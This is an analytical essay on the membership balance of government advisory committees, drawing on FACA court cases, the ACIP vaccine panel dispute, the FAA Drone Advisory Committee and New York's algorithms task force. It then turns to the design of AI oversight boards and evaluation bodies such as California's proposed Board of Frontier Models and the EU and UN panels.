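Making company employees non-voting members can improve a board's decisions, as in the nine-member example. But under the Cheney ruling, it can also free the board from any duty to hear from the companies' critics if the other members are all federal officials.

### Why judges struggle to measure balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't specify which points of view count or how many members each should have. The charter of the federal committee on automated transport called for fair balance, and 14 of its 25 members came from industry. The members included a union official, two mayors and a disability expert, so a judge might have accepted the committee as balanced if the test was whether every affected group had a voice, but might not have if the test was whether one interest dominated.

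In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), a consumer advocacy organisation challenged the membership of a committee that advised the government on limits for bacteria in food. The members came from food companies, universities and government, and none represented a consumer group. Public Citizen lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, but the three judges disagreed about the balance requirement and each wrote a separate opinion.

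Judge Daniel Friedman compared the membership with the committee's job, which he considered technical, and concluded that the agency could fill the seats with scientists without adding consumer advocates. Judge Laurence Silberman thought courts shouldn't decide the question, because a subject can attract an almost unlimited number of viewpoints and choosing among them is a political judgment for which FACA gives no legal standard. Judge Harry Edwards thought courts could enforce the rule and that the agency had broken it, because the committee's work directly affected consumers and they had no representative.

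The committee therefore kept its members, although no two judges had agreed on a test. Friedman and Edwards differed mainly over what kind of question the committee faced. Measuring bacteria is a technical task, but deciding how much illness to tolerate for cheaper food is not. Edwards's view is more persuasive the more a committee has to make such trade-offs.

Other federal appeals courts later split over whether judges can enforce the rule. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether trade committees needed a public health member. In 2020 the First Circuit held that courts could review a committee's balance, in a case about the EPA's ban on its grantees serving on its advisory committees.

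Later that year, a court found that a commission set up by Attorney General William Barr violated the balance requirement. The commission's task was to study policing in the United States, including the public's trust in the police, and all 18 commissioners were current or former law enforcement officials. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, sued. In *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr*, Judge John Bates compared the membership with the breadth of the commission's task and wrote that he could hardly think of a starker violation. He didn't have to decide how many civil rights lawyers or community representatives would have been enough, because the commission had none.

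Bates ordered the commission, whose report was due within weeks, to stop work until it complied with FACA. The commission had also broken the law's rules on charters and open meetings. A later order let the Justice Department publish the report with a notice about the violation, so the ruling discredited the commission's advice but did not lead to new advice from a balanced group.

### The dispute over the vaccine committee

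The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. Its advice has unusual legal weight. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), written by the federal judge who later heard the dispute, lists several laws that refer to the committee. For example, private insurers must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends at no cost to patients, and the government buys vaccines for low-income children from ACIP's list.

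On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines before taking office. He said the dismissals would restore public trust, and accused the old committee of persistent conflicts of interest. He announced the first replacements two days later and added others in September and January. He also removed medical societies from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, on the grounds that they were "special interest groups".

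The new members changed three recommendations in 2025. In June they voted against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September they replaced the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with a decision shared by patient and doctor. In December they voted 8–3 for a similar approach to the hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving the committee.

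The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and in November added a challenge to the committee's new membership. On 6 January 2026 Murphy refused to dismiss the case. He found it plausible that the committee was unfairly tilted towards sceptics of COVID-19 and mRNA vaccines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward*.

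On 16 March, Murphy ruled that the groups would probably win their claim about the committee's balance. The committee's function is to advise on vaccines, and its charter requires certain kinds of expertise. Federal regulations also say that a technical committee should include people with relevant qualifications. Murphy checked the members' published biographies against these requirements.

| Members in March 2026 | Number | Did the order block them? |
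|---|---|---|
| No evidence of vaccine expertise | 6 | Yes |
| Some relevant experience, but too little | 3 | Yes |
| Meaningful vaccine experience | 4 | Yes |
| Appointed in February 2026, assumed qualified | 2 | No |

The first group included a psychiatrist, a children's heart specialist and an emergency physician, who Murphy accepted might be experts in their own fields. He placed Robert Malone in the second group because his only vaccine work in the record was early mRNA research from the 1980s and 1990s. The government had offered little beyond the biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that more evidence might change his view of individuals.

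The judge also considered how Kennedy had chosen the members. Appointments had usually taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's took less than four months even on the most generous reading, with no public notice in the Federal Register, and the government never explained why the process had changed. This part of the test avoids Silberman's objection, since a judge can check whether an agency followed its own procedure without deciding which viewpoints deserve a seat.

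The rest of the test measures expertise more than viewpoints. Murphy reasonably concluded that non-experts can't represent the range of views among experts, but fifteen vaccine specialists who all agreed with Kennedy would pass that part of the test. The 8–3 vote shows that the new members didn't always agree. Murphy didn't rule on whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, so the case didn't test the FACA rule that best fits a mass replacement by the appointing authority.

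### The remedy and the appeal

The medical groups wanted Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government asked him to block only as many members as balance required. He thought this would amount to choosing the committee by veto, so he suspended all 13 appointments he had reviewed, along with the votes those members had taken. He also suspended the January cuts, because Congress had written the committee into the vaccine laws and the CDC couldn't bypass it. The ruling brought back the childhood schedule from June 2024, according to *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026).

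The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued that appointing someone to an advisory committee changes nobody's legal rights. They said any harm to doctors comes later, when the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, so a court should review that decision instead. They also objected that Murphy had checked credentials himself without naming a standard, and warned that other judges could do the same to committees across the government.

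The first argument would make the duty of balance very hard to enforce. Most advisory committees cannot make binding decisions, so appointments to them would almost never be open to challenge. A court could still strike down a decision that relied on an unbalanced committee's advice, but by then the committee would already have finished its work. The complaint about standards is stronger, given the three opinions in 1989 and the split since.

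The medical groups had to argue that the committee was influential enough to harm them but still advisory, since FACA covers only advisory bodies. When Murphy asked whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision had taken the committee outside FACA, they replied that the committee's recommendations take effect only once the CDC's director adopts them, a point the government now uses against them.

At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the First Circuit's judges seemed more troubled by the remedy than by the finding of imbalance. Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). The committee had not met since the March ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and would probably cancel a third, due later in October.

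The two sides blame each other for this paralysis. Murphy left Kennedy free to appoint a balanced committee. The government replied that new members would probably need the court's approval and that, meanwhile, the committee couldn't recommend newly licensed vaccines. On 10 November, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) still described the consequences as unsettled.

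The administration also pursued its vaccine policy without the committee. A duty of balance governs who gives official advice, but it doesn't require a president to wait for that advice. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in August that recommended fewer vaccines for most children. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that Kennedy was looking that same month for members for the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a separate body that had last met in 2024.

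### Advisers' politics under the balance rule

FACA's balance rule was in force throughout the two decades that Feinstein and Hemel studied, but federal advisers still tended to lean towards the president's party, judging by their campaign donations. If the rule had forced each administration to appoint a similar political mix, the average adviser's political position should have changed little when a new president took office.

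This suggests that FACA leaves presidents plenty of room to choose advisers who share their outlook, but it doesn't show that administrations routinely broke the law. FACA requires a balance of views relevant to a committee's work, and an adviser's party may have little to do with their views on food bacteria or braking systems. A committee can also lean left or right on average and still have members on both sides. The study has scores for roughly one adviser per committee, which is enough to describe the whole system but not to identify an unbalanced committee.

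### Balance duties and fixed seats

A general duty of balance lets a court consider whether appointees' knowledge fits the job, even when the appointments would satisfy a quota but defeat its purpose. If the law had instead reserved most of the vaccine committee's seats for doctors, Kennedy could have filled many of them with the same psychiatrist, heart specialist and emergency physician. The balance required can also change with a committee's work, whereas a list of seats for a new technology may omit a group that becomes important five years later.

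A quota is much easier to enforce, because anyone with a membership list can see whether a seat is empty or held by someone without the required background. A health secretary who dismissed everyone on the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines would still have to find two pediatricians and a lawyer who has represented injured people. Murphy's ruling, by contrast, came nine months after Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, and by then the new members had changed three recommendations.

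Seats fixed by statute also stop an administration from loosening the standard it has to meet, because only Congress can remove them. Murphy relied heavily on the committee's charter and its membership balance plan, which sets out the mix of expertise the agency intends to have. The executive branch writes both documents. In December 2025, during the lawsuit, it repealed the general requirement for agencies to prepare balance plans, although the vaccine committee's own plan remained in place.

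A law could combine the two methods by fixing a few seats for groups that an appointing authority might want to exclude, defining the expertise the other members need, and applying a duty of balance to the whole committee. It would also need a rule for what happens when a court finds the membership unlawful, such as keeping the previous members in place until qualified successors take over. Murphy's order suspended Kennedy's appointees without bringing back the people they had replaced, which left the committee with two members who could serve.

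## Chairs, working groups and access to information

Before members vote, someone has to choose the question, write a draft and decide who can read it. The people who do this may have more influence than most of the members, but a court that reviews a committee's membership under FACA's balance rule looks at who holds the seats.

Even the order of votes can decide a result. Suppose a nine-member board must choose between local drone rules, federal rules only, and a trial of local rules in a few cities. Three members rank the options local, trial, federal; three rank them federal, local, trial; and three rank them trial, federal, local. Local rules then beat a trial, federal rules beat local rules, and a trial beats federal rules, each by six votes to three. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left for the second vote always wins, as long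 as members vote for what they prefer each time. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by setting the order.

### Who led the Drone Advisory Committee

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Drone Advisory Committee in 2016 to advise it on fitting drones into the national airspace. According to *FAA Announces Membership and First Meeting of Drone Advisory Committee* (2016), the agency named 35 members with help from RTCA, a contractor that ran several FAA committees, and Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, became chair. Grouped by employer, 19 of the 35 members (54%) came from companies that made, supplied or used drones, or from the drone trade association. That count leaves out UPS, which RTCA listed with conventional aviation. Two members were university researchers and three were state or local officials, including Ed Lee, the mayor of San Francisco.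 No member came from a privacy or consumer group.

The committee had a subcommittee and three task groups, which did most of the drafting. The minutes in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC's) *Joint Appendix*, a set of court documents from a lawsuit it brought, show who led each of them in 2017.

| Body | Employers of its leaders | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Advisory Committee | Intel | Public |
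| Subcommittee | 3D Robotics, United Airlines | Generally closed |
| Task group on state and local powers | DJI, Alabama's transport department | Closed |
| Task group on access to airspace | Northrop Grumman, Amazon | Closed |
| Task group on funding | American Airlines, the drone trade association | Closed |

Eight of the nine leaders came from companies or a trade association, while the drone industry held a much smaller share of the seats. Two of the eight worked for airlines, whose interests differ from those of drone makers.

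Krzanich sometimes steered the committee in ways a drone company would not want. In January 2017 he led a discussion about a press release on the local powers group. Some hoped the release would slow the pace of local drone laws, but members decided against it. In May he told the local powers group that it might be working on enforcement before anyone knew what states and cities wanted, and sent it back to find out.

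### Choosing the question

At the first meeting, in September 2016, a survey of members identified safety and privacy as the public's most pressing concerns. The committee asked for a task group on "Pre-Emption and Privacy", which would describe the privacy problems and say which level of government should handle them. (Pre-emption is the power of federal law to override state and local law.)

The group then drafted its own assignment, which its leaders presented in January 2017. According to the minutes, the draft covered low-altitude airspace, the roles of each level of government, enforcement, education, technology and local operations. Privacy was no longer a separate topic, though it could still come up under the others. EPIC later accused the committee of ignoring privacy risks after naming them as a top public concern. The FAA also had the committee delete a reference to countermeasures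 against drones from the assignment, because the FAA was handling that subject with other federal agencies.

The task group on access to airspace was also free to choose its focus, and it concentrated on low flights beyond the operator's line of sight around the country's 37 largest airports. One member asked whether starting in rural areas would carry less risk and win more public support, and was told that rural flights were already taking place under waivers and did not address market demand.

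### The dispute over local powers

The group on state and local powers dealt with the most contentious subject. Federal law generally stops cities from restricting flights, but drones fly much closer to homes than airliners do. Lee wanted cities to be able to set reasonable limits on the time, place and manner of flights below 200 feet. Companies feared having to follow thousands of different local rules. Two trade associations in the group had filed a court brief against an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned low flights over private property without permission. A federal judge struck down those restrictions in September 2017.

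One of the group's co-chairs was Brendan Schulman, a lobbyist for DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the US drone market. Under the subcommittee's rules, task group members served for their expertise and did not represent anyone. Schulman was DJI's vice president for policy and legal affairs, so his role confused experts with representatives, a problem GAO had also found at other agencies. Schulman replied that his work on drone policy was no secret and was why he had useful expertise.

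Local officials said industry outnumbered them. In July 2017 Lee's aide asked for one local government member for every industry member and complained that San Francisco had only observers in the group. At a later meeting, another member read out an email in which San Francisco had declined membership and offered to observe instead. RTCA said it had also invited most of the associations that represent local governments, and that they had declined. The shortage of local members was therefore partly the local governments' own choice, but taking part required a lot of time. James Grimsley, a group member from the University of Oklahoma who had helped found a drone technology company, wrote in an email that this was "the full time job for the industry lobbyists", while people like himself had other work. He later said the email was probably unfair to the group as a whole.

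The committee tried to hear from more local officials. The research organisation MITRE held focus groups at national conferences of mayors and county officials. But MITRE presented the findings to the committee in November 2017, at the same meeting where the task group presented its finished principles.

### Who could read the drafts

In autumn 2017 RTCA told members of the local powers group that they had to sign a broad confidentiality agreement to stay. Some state and local members objected that their open-meetings laws might not allow it. According to Washington Post articles that EPIC filed with the court, several groups that raised concerns then did not receive drafts of the "common ground" positions meant to represent their views. An RTCA executive sent the drafts to others and asked them not to pass them on. RTCA later released the drafts to everyone, whether or not they had signed.

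By then six parties had sent the group a "statement of dissent". They included Lee, the national associations of cities, counties and state legislatures, and the group's other co-chair, John Eagerton of Alabama's transport department. They wrote that many of them "have been obstructed from meaningful participation".

Earlier in the year, RTCA's president, Margaret Jenny, and the FAA had tried to replace Schulman, partly because they preferred someone who worked for a US firm and whose main job was not lobbying. The group voted to keep him. In September Jenny proposed shutting the group down, writing that it could not reach a good outcome while it was unbalanced.

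Dan Elwell, the FAA's deputy administrator, told the Post that managing the group was not the agency's job: "If we meddle, if we get in there, they're not advising us." FACA's provision against improper influence by the appointing authority partly supports this. But FACA also requires a federal official to call or approve each committee meeting. Elwell was that official, and the committee's charter had him approve the subgroups' agendas too. He could have made sure that every member received the drafts without telling anyone what to write.

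### Consensus without agreement

The committee worked by consensus, which Jenny defined as a result that everyone could live with and support, with any dissent recorded and sent to the FAA. To reach consensus, members of the local powers group went into the field to test how well people on the ground can judge a drone's altitude. They also debated whether to draw a "line in the sky" below which local governments would be in charge, with each person arguing the side they disagreed with.

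They agreed on five of nine principles, including that local drone laws should go through a public process and that none of the principles should apply to crewed aircraft. They did not agree on private property, take-off and landing, the difficulty of judging altitude, or who should oversee the safety of the aircraft.

The group also argued over how to present the four disputed principles. RTCA's first slides called each one a "common principle" and listed the local officials' version as an "alternate opinion response". After complaints, RTCA relabelled the two versions "Option 1" and "Option 2". Lee's aide still objected, because the first option appeared as the group's work and the second as the view of a few members. Others replied that this was accurate, since the whole group had discussed only the first option.

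Someone then asked whether the principles would have been different if local government and industry had held equal seats. The co-chairs said that the ratio mattered less than whether a member had a good idea. That may be true of technical problems, but the two sides wanted different things on the four disputed principles.

A consensus rule favours whoever is happier with the existing law, because they lose little by refusing to agree. Here that was mostly the companies, since federal law already limited what cities could do. But the rule also helped the local officials, because with a majority vote, a group dominated by industry might have sent the FAA its own version as the official recommendation.

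### What the FAA did with the advice

The committee accepted the nine principles as a presentation, without making them recommendations. Elwell said the lack of agreement was no surprise, because Congress had failed to settle many of the same questions. He planned to reconstitute the group and give it technical work on a new pilot programme, in which states and cities would test more advanced drone flights with companies. The administration had chosen this next step on local powers without waiting for the committee. The transport secretary had announced the idea in May, and President Trump had signed the order for the programme two weeks before the November meeting.

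The access group did better. The committee had already made it rewrite a recommendation that favoured mobile phone networks for controlling drones, so that the text no longer depended on one technology. In November 2017 the committee approved all five of the group's recommendations after small changes. They asked the FAA to:

- give priority to rules for small drones flying beyond the operator's sight, below 400 feet and near major airports
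- set navigation requirements that do not depend on a particular technology
- work out the minimum requirements for controlling low-flying drones
- set up a trial route for commercial operators under the rules for small air carriers
- plan beyond the first 24 months.

Elwell called the recommendations "superb". In 2019 the FAA issued its first air carrier certificate for a drone operator to Wing, a drone delivery company that began inside Google. The certificate fits the fourth recommendation, and the head of the Wing project had been on the committee. But Wing could have applied without the committee's help, so the certificate doesn't show that the recommendation changed anything.

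The funding group's advice mattered less. Its interim report, which the committee approved in July 2017, recommended that Congress give the FAA more money and staff, and suggested that drone companies might later pay for an automated traffic system based on how much they used it. Elwell said the FAA had little control over its own funding and so was less interested in this work.

### EPIC's lawsuit

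In March 2018 EPIC requested all records of the committee and its subgroups. It received no reply and sued in April. In February 2019 a federal district court ordered the FAA to release any undisclosed records of the full committee, and the agency produced 652 pages, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. But the court held that the FAA could withhold the subgroups' own papers unless the subgroups had given them to the committee.

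EPIC appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021). FACA's definition of an advisory committee includes subcommittees and task forces set up to get advice "for" a federal agency. The majority read this to cover only groups that advise the agency directly. The drone subgroups reported to the committee, and their rules barred them from sending recommendations to the FAA. The papers that stayed secret included minutes of subgroup meetings and drafts of proposals that never reached the committee.

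The majority recognised an exception for a parent committee that rubber-stamps a subgroup's work. It found no sign of this in the public minutes, which showed the committee ordering changes and debating the proposals.

Judge Robert Wilkins dissented, arguing that advice is "for" an agency if the agency set up the group and meant to benefit from its work. The FAA had created the subgroups, controlled much of their membership and said publicly that they would help it set priorities. Wilkins also thought EPIC should have had the chance to gather evidence of rubber-stamping before the courts dismissed that part of the case. He wrote that the ruling "greenlights an easily abusable system", because an agency can have companies write its advice in private and then pass it through a public committee.

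Wilkins has the better argument on evidence. Minutes of the public meetings can show that the committee changed a draft, but not who wrote it or which ideas the task group had already rejected. If a task group rejected a privacy proposal, for example, the public record might not mention it. Task group papers are also some of the best evidence on whether a board's membership affects its advice.

In June 2021 EPIC (2021) asked the full court to rehear the case.

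### The case for private drafting

The FAA argued that confidentiality encourages open debate. People can suggest an idea or concede a point without reading about it in the press the next day. The exercise in which members argued against their own views might not have worked with their employers' customers and competitors in the audience. Stephen Ucci, a Rhode Island legislator in the local powers group, thought the group's discussions were good for both the country and the industry.

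The D.C. Circuit also argued that applying FACA to every subgroup would be impractical, because each one would need its own charter, balanced membership and public meetings. The committee consisted mostly of senior executives, who relied on specialists to work out the details, as leaders of any large organisation do. Wilkins replied that agencies could avoid the extra requirements by letting a committee create its own subgroups, or by limiting subgroups to staff work such as gathering information. The majority doubted that staff could be useful to an advisory committee without giving advice.

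These are good reasons for holding some meetings in private, but they don't justify keeping drafts from the group's own members. They also get weaker once the work is over. An agency could publish subgroup minutes and drafts when the committee votes, which would protect the early discussion and still let outsiders see how the text changed.

### Later changes to the committee

By March 2018 the committee had 31 members, not counting the FAA's official. Lee had died in December 2017, and the two remaining government members were a county commissioner from Kansas and a state aviation official from Wisconsin. RTCA listed three people under research and academia, including a vice president of the defence company Lockheed Martin.

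The committee's charter expired in May 2018, and the FAA issued a new one in June. The new committee said it would stop using subcommittees and working groups, according to the advocacy group People For the American Way. EPIC's lawsuit may have encouraged this, although the dispute over local powers was reason enough for the FAA to change the arrangement. Krzanich's successor as chair, Michael Chasen of the drone company PrecisionHawk, also came from industry.

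The FAA later expanded the committee's scope to include air taxis and renamed it the Advanced Aviation Advisory Committee. A 2024 law provides for an Unmanned and Autonomous Flight Advisory Committee to replace it.

### New York's task force on automated decisions

New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force had a very different membership but a similar problem with information. A 2018 city law created it to recommend how the city should manage software that helps agencies make decisions about residents. Its members included academics, civil rights advocates and officials from city agencies such as the police and education departments. All three of its chairs at the time of its final report were city officials (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

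The task force was advisory, and the law did not require the city to disclose information whose release would reveal proprietary material or interfere with law enforcement. At a city council hearing in April 2019, the chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said that the task force did not know which systems the city used and had no plan to compile or publish a list. Members told the council they were frustrated by the slow progress and the city's reluctance to disclose its systems. Two of the academic members testified together, in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019). At a public forum later that month, members confirmed that they still had no list, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a privacy group.

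Part of the difficulty was deciding what belonged on a list, since a broad definition could cover calculators and spreadsheets. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps for AI regulation* quotes a member from outside government who argued that the decision should depend on what a system is used for. The list would then include a spreadsheet that ranks families for a child welfare visit, but not one that tracks office supplies. That seems workable, and the task force could have started with the obvious cases. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published its own list of city systems that April.

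The chairs also limited what the task force could achieve by interpreting its mandate narrowly. In comments published by the AI Now Institute (2019), outside groups urged the chairs to read it more broadly and recommend steps that the city could take immediately. The groups cited an Idaho law that stops vendors from claiming trade secrecy over the tools that courts use to assess defendants before trial.

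The final report, in November 2019, recommended building the city's capacity to manage these systems, broadening public discussion and giving officials formal responsibility for the work. It acknowledged that members disagreed on some points. Its acknowledgments list 12 city agencies and offices that provided insights or briefings, so members learned something about the city's software. But agencies choose what to present in a briefing, and members without a full list could not tell what had been left out. Outside evaluators of AI models have the same problem when the developer decides what they can see.

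After the task force's report came out, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who had served on the task force, said the city had stonewalled requests for basic information. She told WNYC that the report "could have been written without a task force convened" (*New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses Algorithms*). In December AI Now published a dissenting "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes*, edited by Richardson (2019). *Confronting Black Boxes* describes the opacity of both the technology and the city's process as obstacles. According to PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019), the shadow report also revealed infighting among the task force's members.

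The city created the post of algorithms officer, and a City Hall spokesperson said the officer would continue the task force's work. Richardson dismissed the post as a way for the mayor to look active, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Stoyanovich was more positive in the city's press release, though she noted that managing such systems is difficult.

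The information the task force lacked belonged to the city, so more seats for academics or advocates would not have helped much. The law could have required each agency to give members a list of its systems before the first meeting, with a written reason for anything it withheld.

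## AI boards and evaluation bodies so far

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have given a nine-member board a vote on the state's rules for frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Most AI bodies that governments have set up can only advise or test, while two AI companies have created bodies with more formal power.

### California's Board of Frontier Models

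California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied mainly to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It required a state department, the Government Operations Agency, to issue each year an updated computing threshold for deciding which models the law covered, requirements for the auditors whom developers had to hire, and guidance on preventing catastrophic harm. The Board of Frontier Models had to approve each of these before it could take effect. The bill divides the board's seats as follows.

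| Seats | Who sits | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
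| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | No stated qualification | Senate Rules Committee |

Industry had one guaranteed seat, or 11%, compared with 29% on the Kansas vehicle committee. Academics had 22%, a larger share than on any of the self-driving vehicle committees. The bill reserved no seats for workers, consumers or the general public, although the Senate committee could have filled its two open seats from these groups.

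The bill barred anyone with a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, which would presumably have excluded employees of OpenAI or Google because of their salaries. The industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a company too small for the law to cover, or from one that builds products on other developers' models. That person could explain what a rule would cost a start-up, but might never have worked on a frontier model. They might also welcome strict rules for their company's large rivals, or worry that its supplier would pass on the cost.

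The ban applied only at the time of appointment and during the term. A researcher could have left a frontier developer, sold their shares and joined the board the next day. With so few experts outside the companies, former employees might have been the board's best source of frontier experience, but the bill set no waiting period before they could return to a developer after serving. It also didn't define "financial interest", so it was unclear whether a research grant from Google would keep a professor out of an academic seat.

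Members had to be free of outside influence and could not "seek or take instructions from another". Yet each served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, for at most eight consecutive years. The governor could not lawfully tell members how to vote, but could have dismissed five of the nine at any time without giving a reason, including after a vote. The Senate had to confirm any replacement, which would have slowed a governor trying to add allies to the board, but not one trying to stop it from approving anything.

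California's board would have voted on rules rather than AI systems, so members who favour the companies would have voted no, instead of yes as in the nine-member example. If a rule needed five votes and three members always opposed it, the same arithmetic would have cut a good rule's chance of passing from 73% to 23%. The bill didn't specify a quorum or a majority, so it is unclear whether an empty seat would have counted as a vote against.

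The statute limited the damage a deadlock could cause. The original threshold stayed in force if no new one took effect, and developers' basic duties came from the statute itself. But even a board that worked well couldn't have kept the law's coverage fully up to date, because the agency could change the computing figure but not the $100 million condition, which rose only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a developer could have trained an equally capable model for less than that amount and fallen outside the law.

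Newsom's stated objection was about the evidence behind the bill, not the board's seats. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53, the successor he signed in September 2025, has no such board and relies mainly on developers publishing their safety plans. A July 2025 draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The final law asks the state's technology department to send the legislature recommended changes.

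The July draft did divide the seats of another group in detail. A 14-member consortium would write one report planning a public computing cluster, then dissolve. It would have four members from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four technical experts. SB 1047 had listed similar interests without fixing their numbers. Labour and consumer advocates gained guaranteed seats on the consortium, though they had had no guaranteed seats on the board that would have approved safety rules.

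### Chief executives, scientists and stakeholders

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the EU and the UN have each created advisory bodies on AI, with very different rules about company members.

| Body | Seats | Who appoints | Independence rule | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS AI Safety and Security Board (2024–25) | 22 at launch | Homeland security secretary | None that kept AI developers off | Advises the secretary and operators of critical infrastructure |
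| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | Independent of AI providers, no instructions, public declarations of interests | Advises the EU's AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model |
| EU advisory forum | Stakeholders, plus five permanent institutional members | European Commission | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests | Advises the Commission and member states |
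| UN scientific panel | 40 | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts | Publishes an annual assessment |

Thirteen of the DHS board's 22 original members (59%) were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Three of the thirteen, the heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman, were there mostly as users of the technology, and the other ten held 45% of the seats. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only university professor. The remaining eight members were three public officials and five people from civil rights groups, think tanks and similar organisations. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, chose the board and deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

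Unlike the lobbyists who fill industry seats in North Carolina and Pennsylvania, chief executives can commit their companies on the spot. In November 2024 DHS published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safe AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, developers, operators and others. It might have tested whether companies comply more readily with rules they helped to write, but there was hardly time. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the board, and DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The law under which Mayorkas created the AI board also lets the secretary exempt a committee from FACA, so the board's critics might not have been able to challenge the balance of its membership in court.

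The EU's AI Act puts experts and representatives in separate bodies. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and, like California's board members, may not seek or take instructions. Representatives sit on the advisory forum, where the Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, small and large firms. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies and its three standards organisations have permanent seats on the forum. Separating the two roles avoids the confusion between representatives and experts that GAO found in US committees.

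Unlike most advisory committees, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. New York's task force had no comparable powers. But the Commission decides whether to act, and it picks the panel's members. It must also decide how strictly to interpret "independent" in a field where many of the best-known professors have received company funding.

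The UN's panel has the widest appointing authority. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Company scientists can serve, but no more than two members may share an employer or a nationality. Members have three-year terms, and no single government can dismiss the whole panel, as DHS did with its board. The panel's weakness is that it covers only non-military AI and must summarise research for governments without prescribing policy.

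### Government testers

An evaluation body usually has no seats to divide. Its director hires the staff, so the important questions are who picks the director, where the staff worked before, and who can see the results.

The US body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current name, its third, and describes its duties. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also industry's main contact in the government and represents the country abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies".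 These duties can conflict, because a bad test result might give a foreign regulator grounds to restrict an American model.

In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. A tester that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, whatever its staff think of them.

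Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. A department official said it had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

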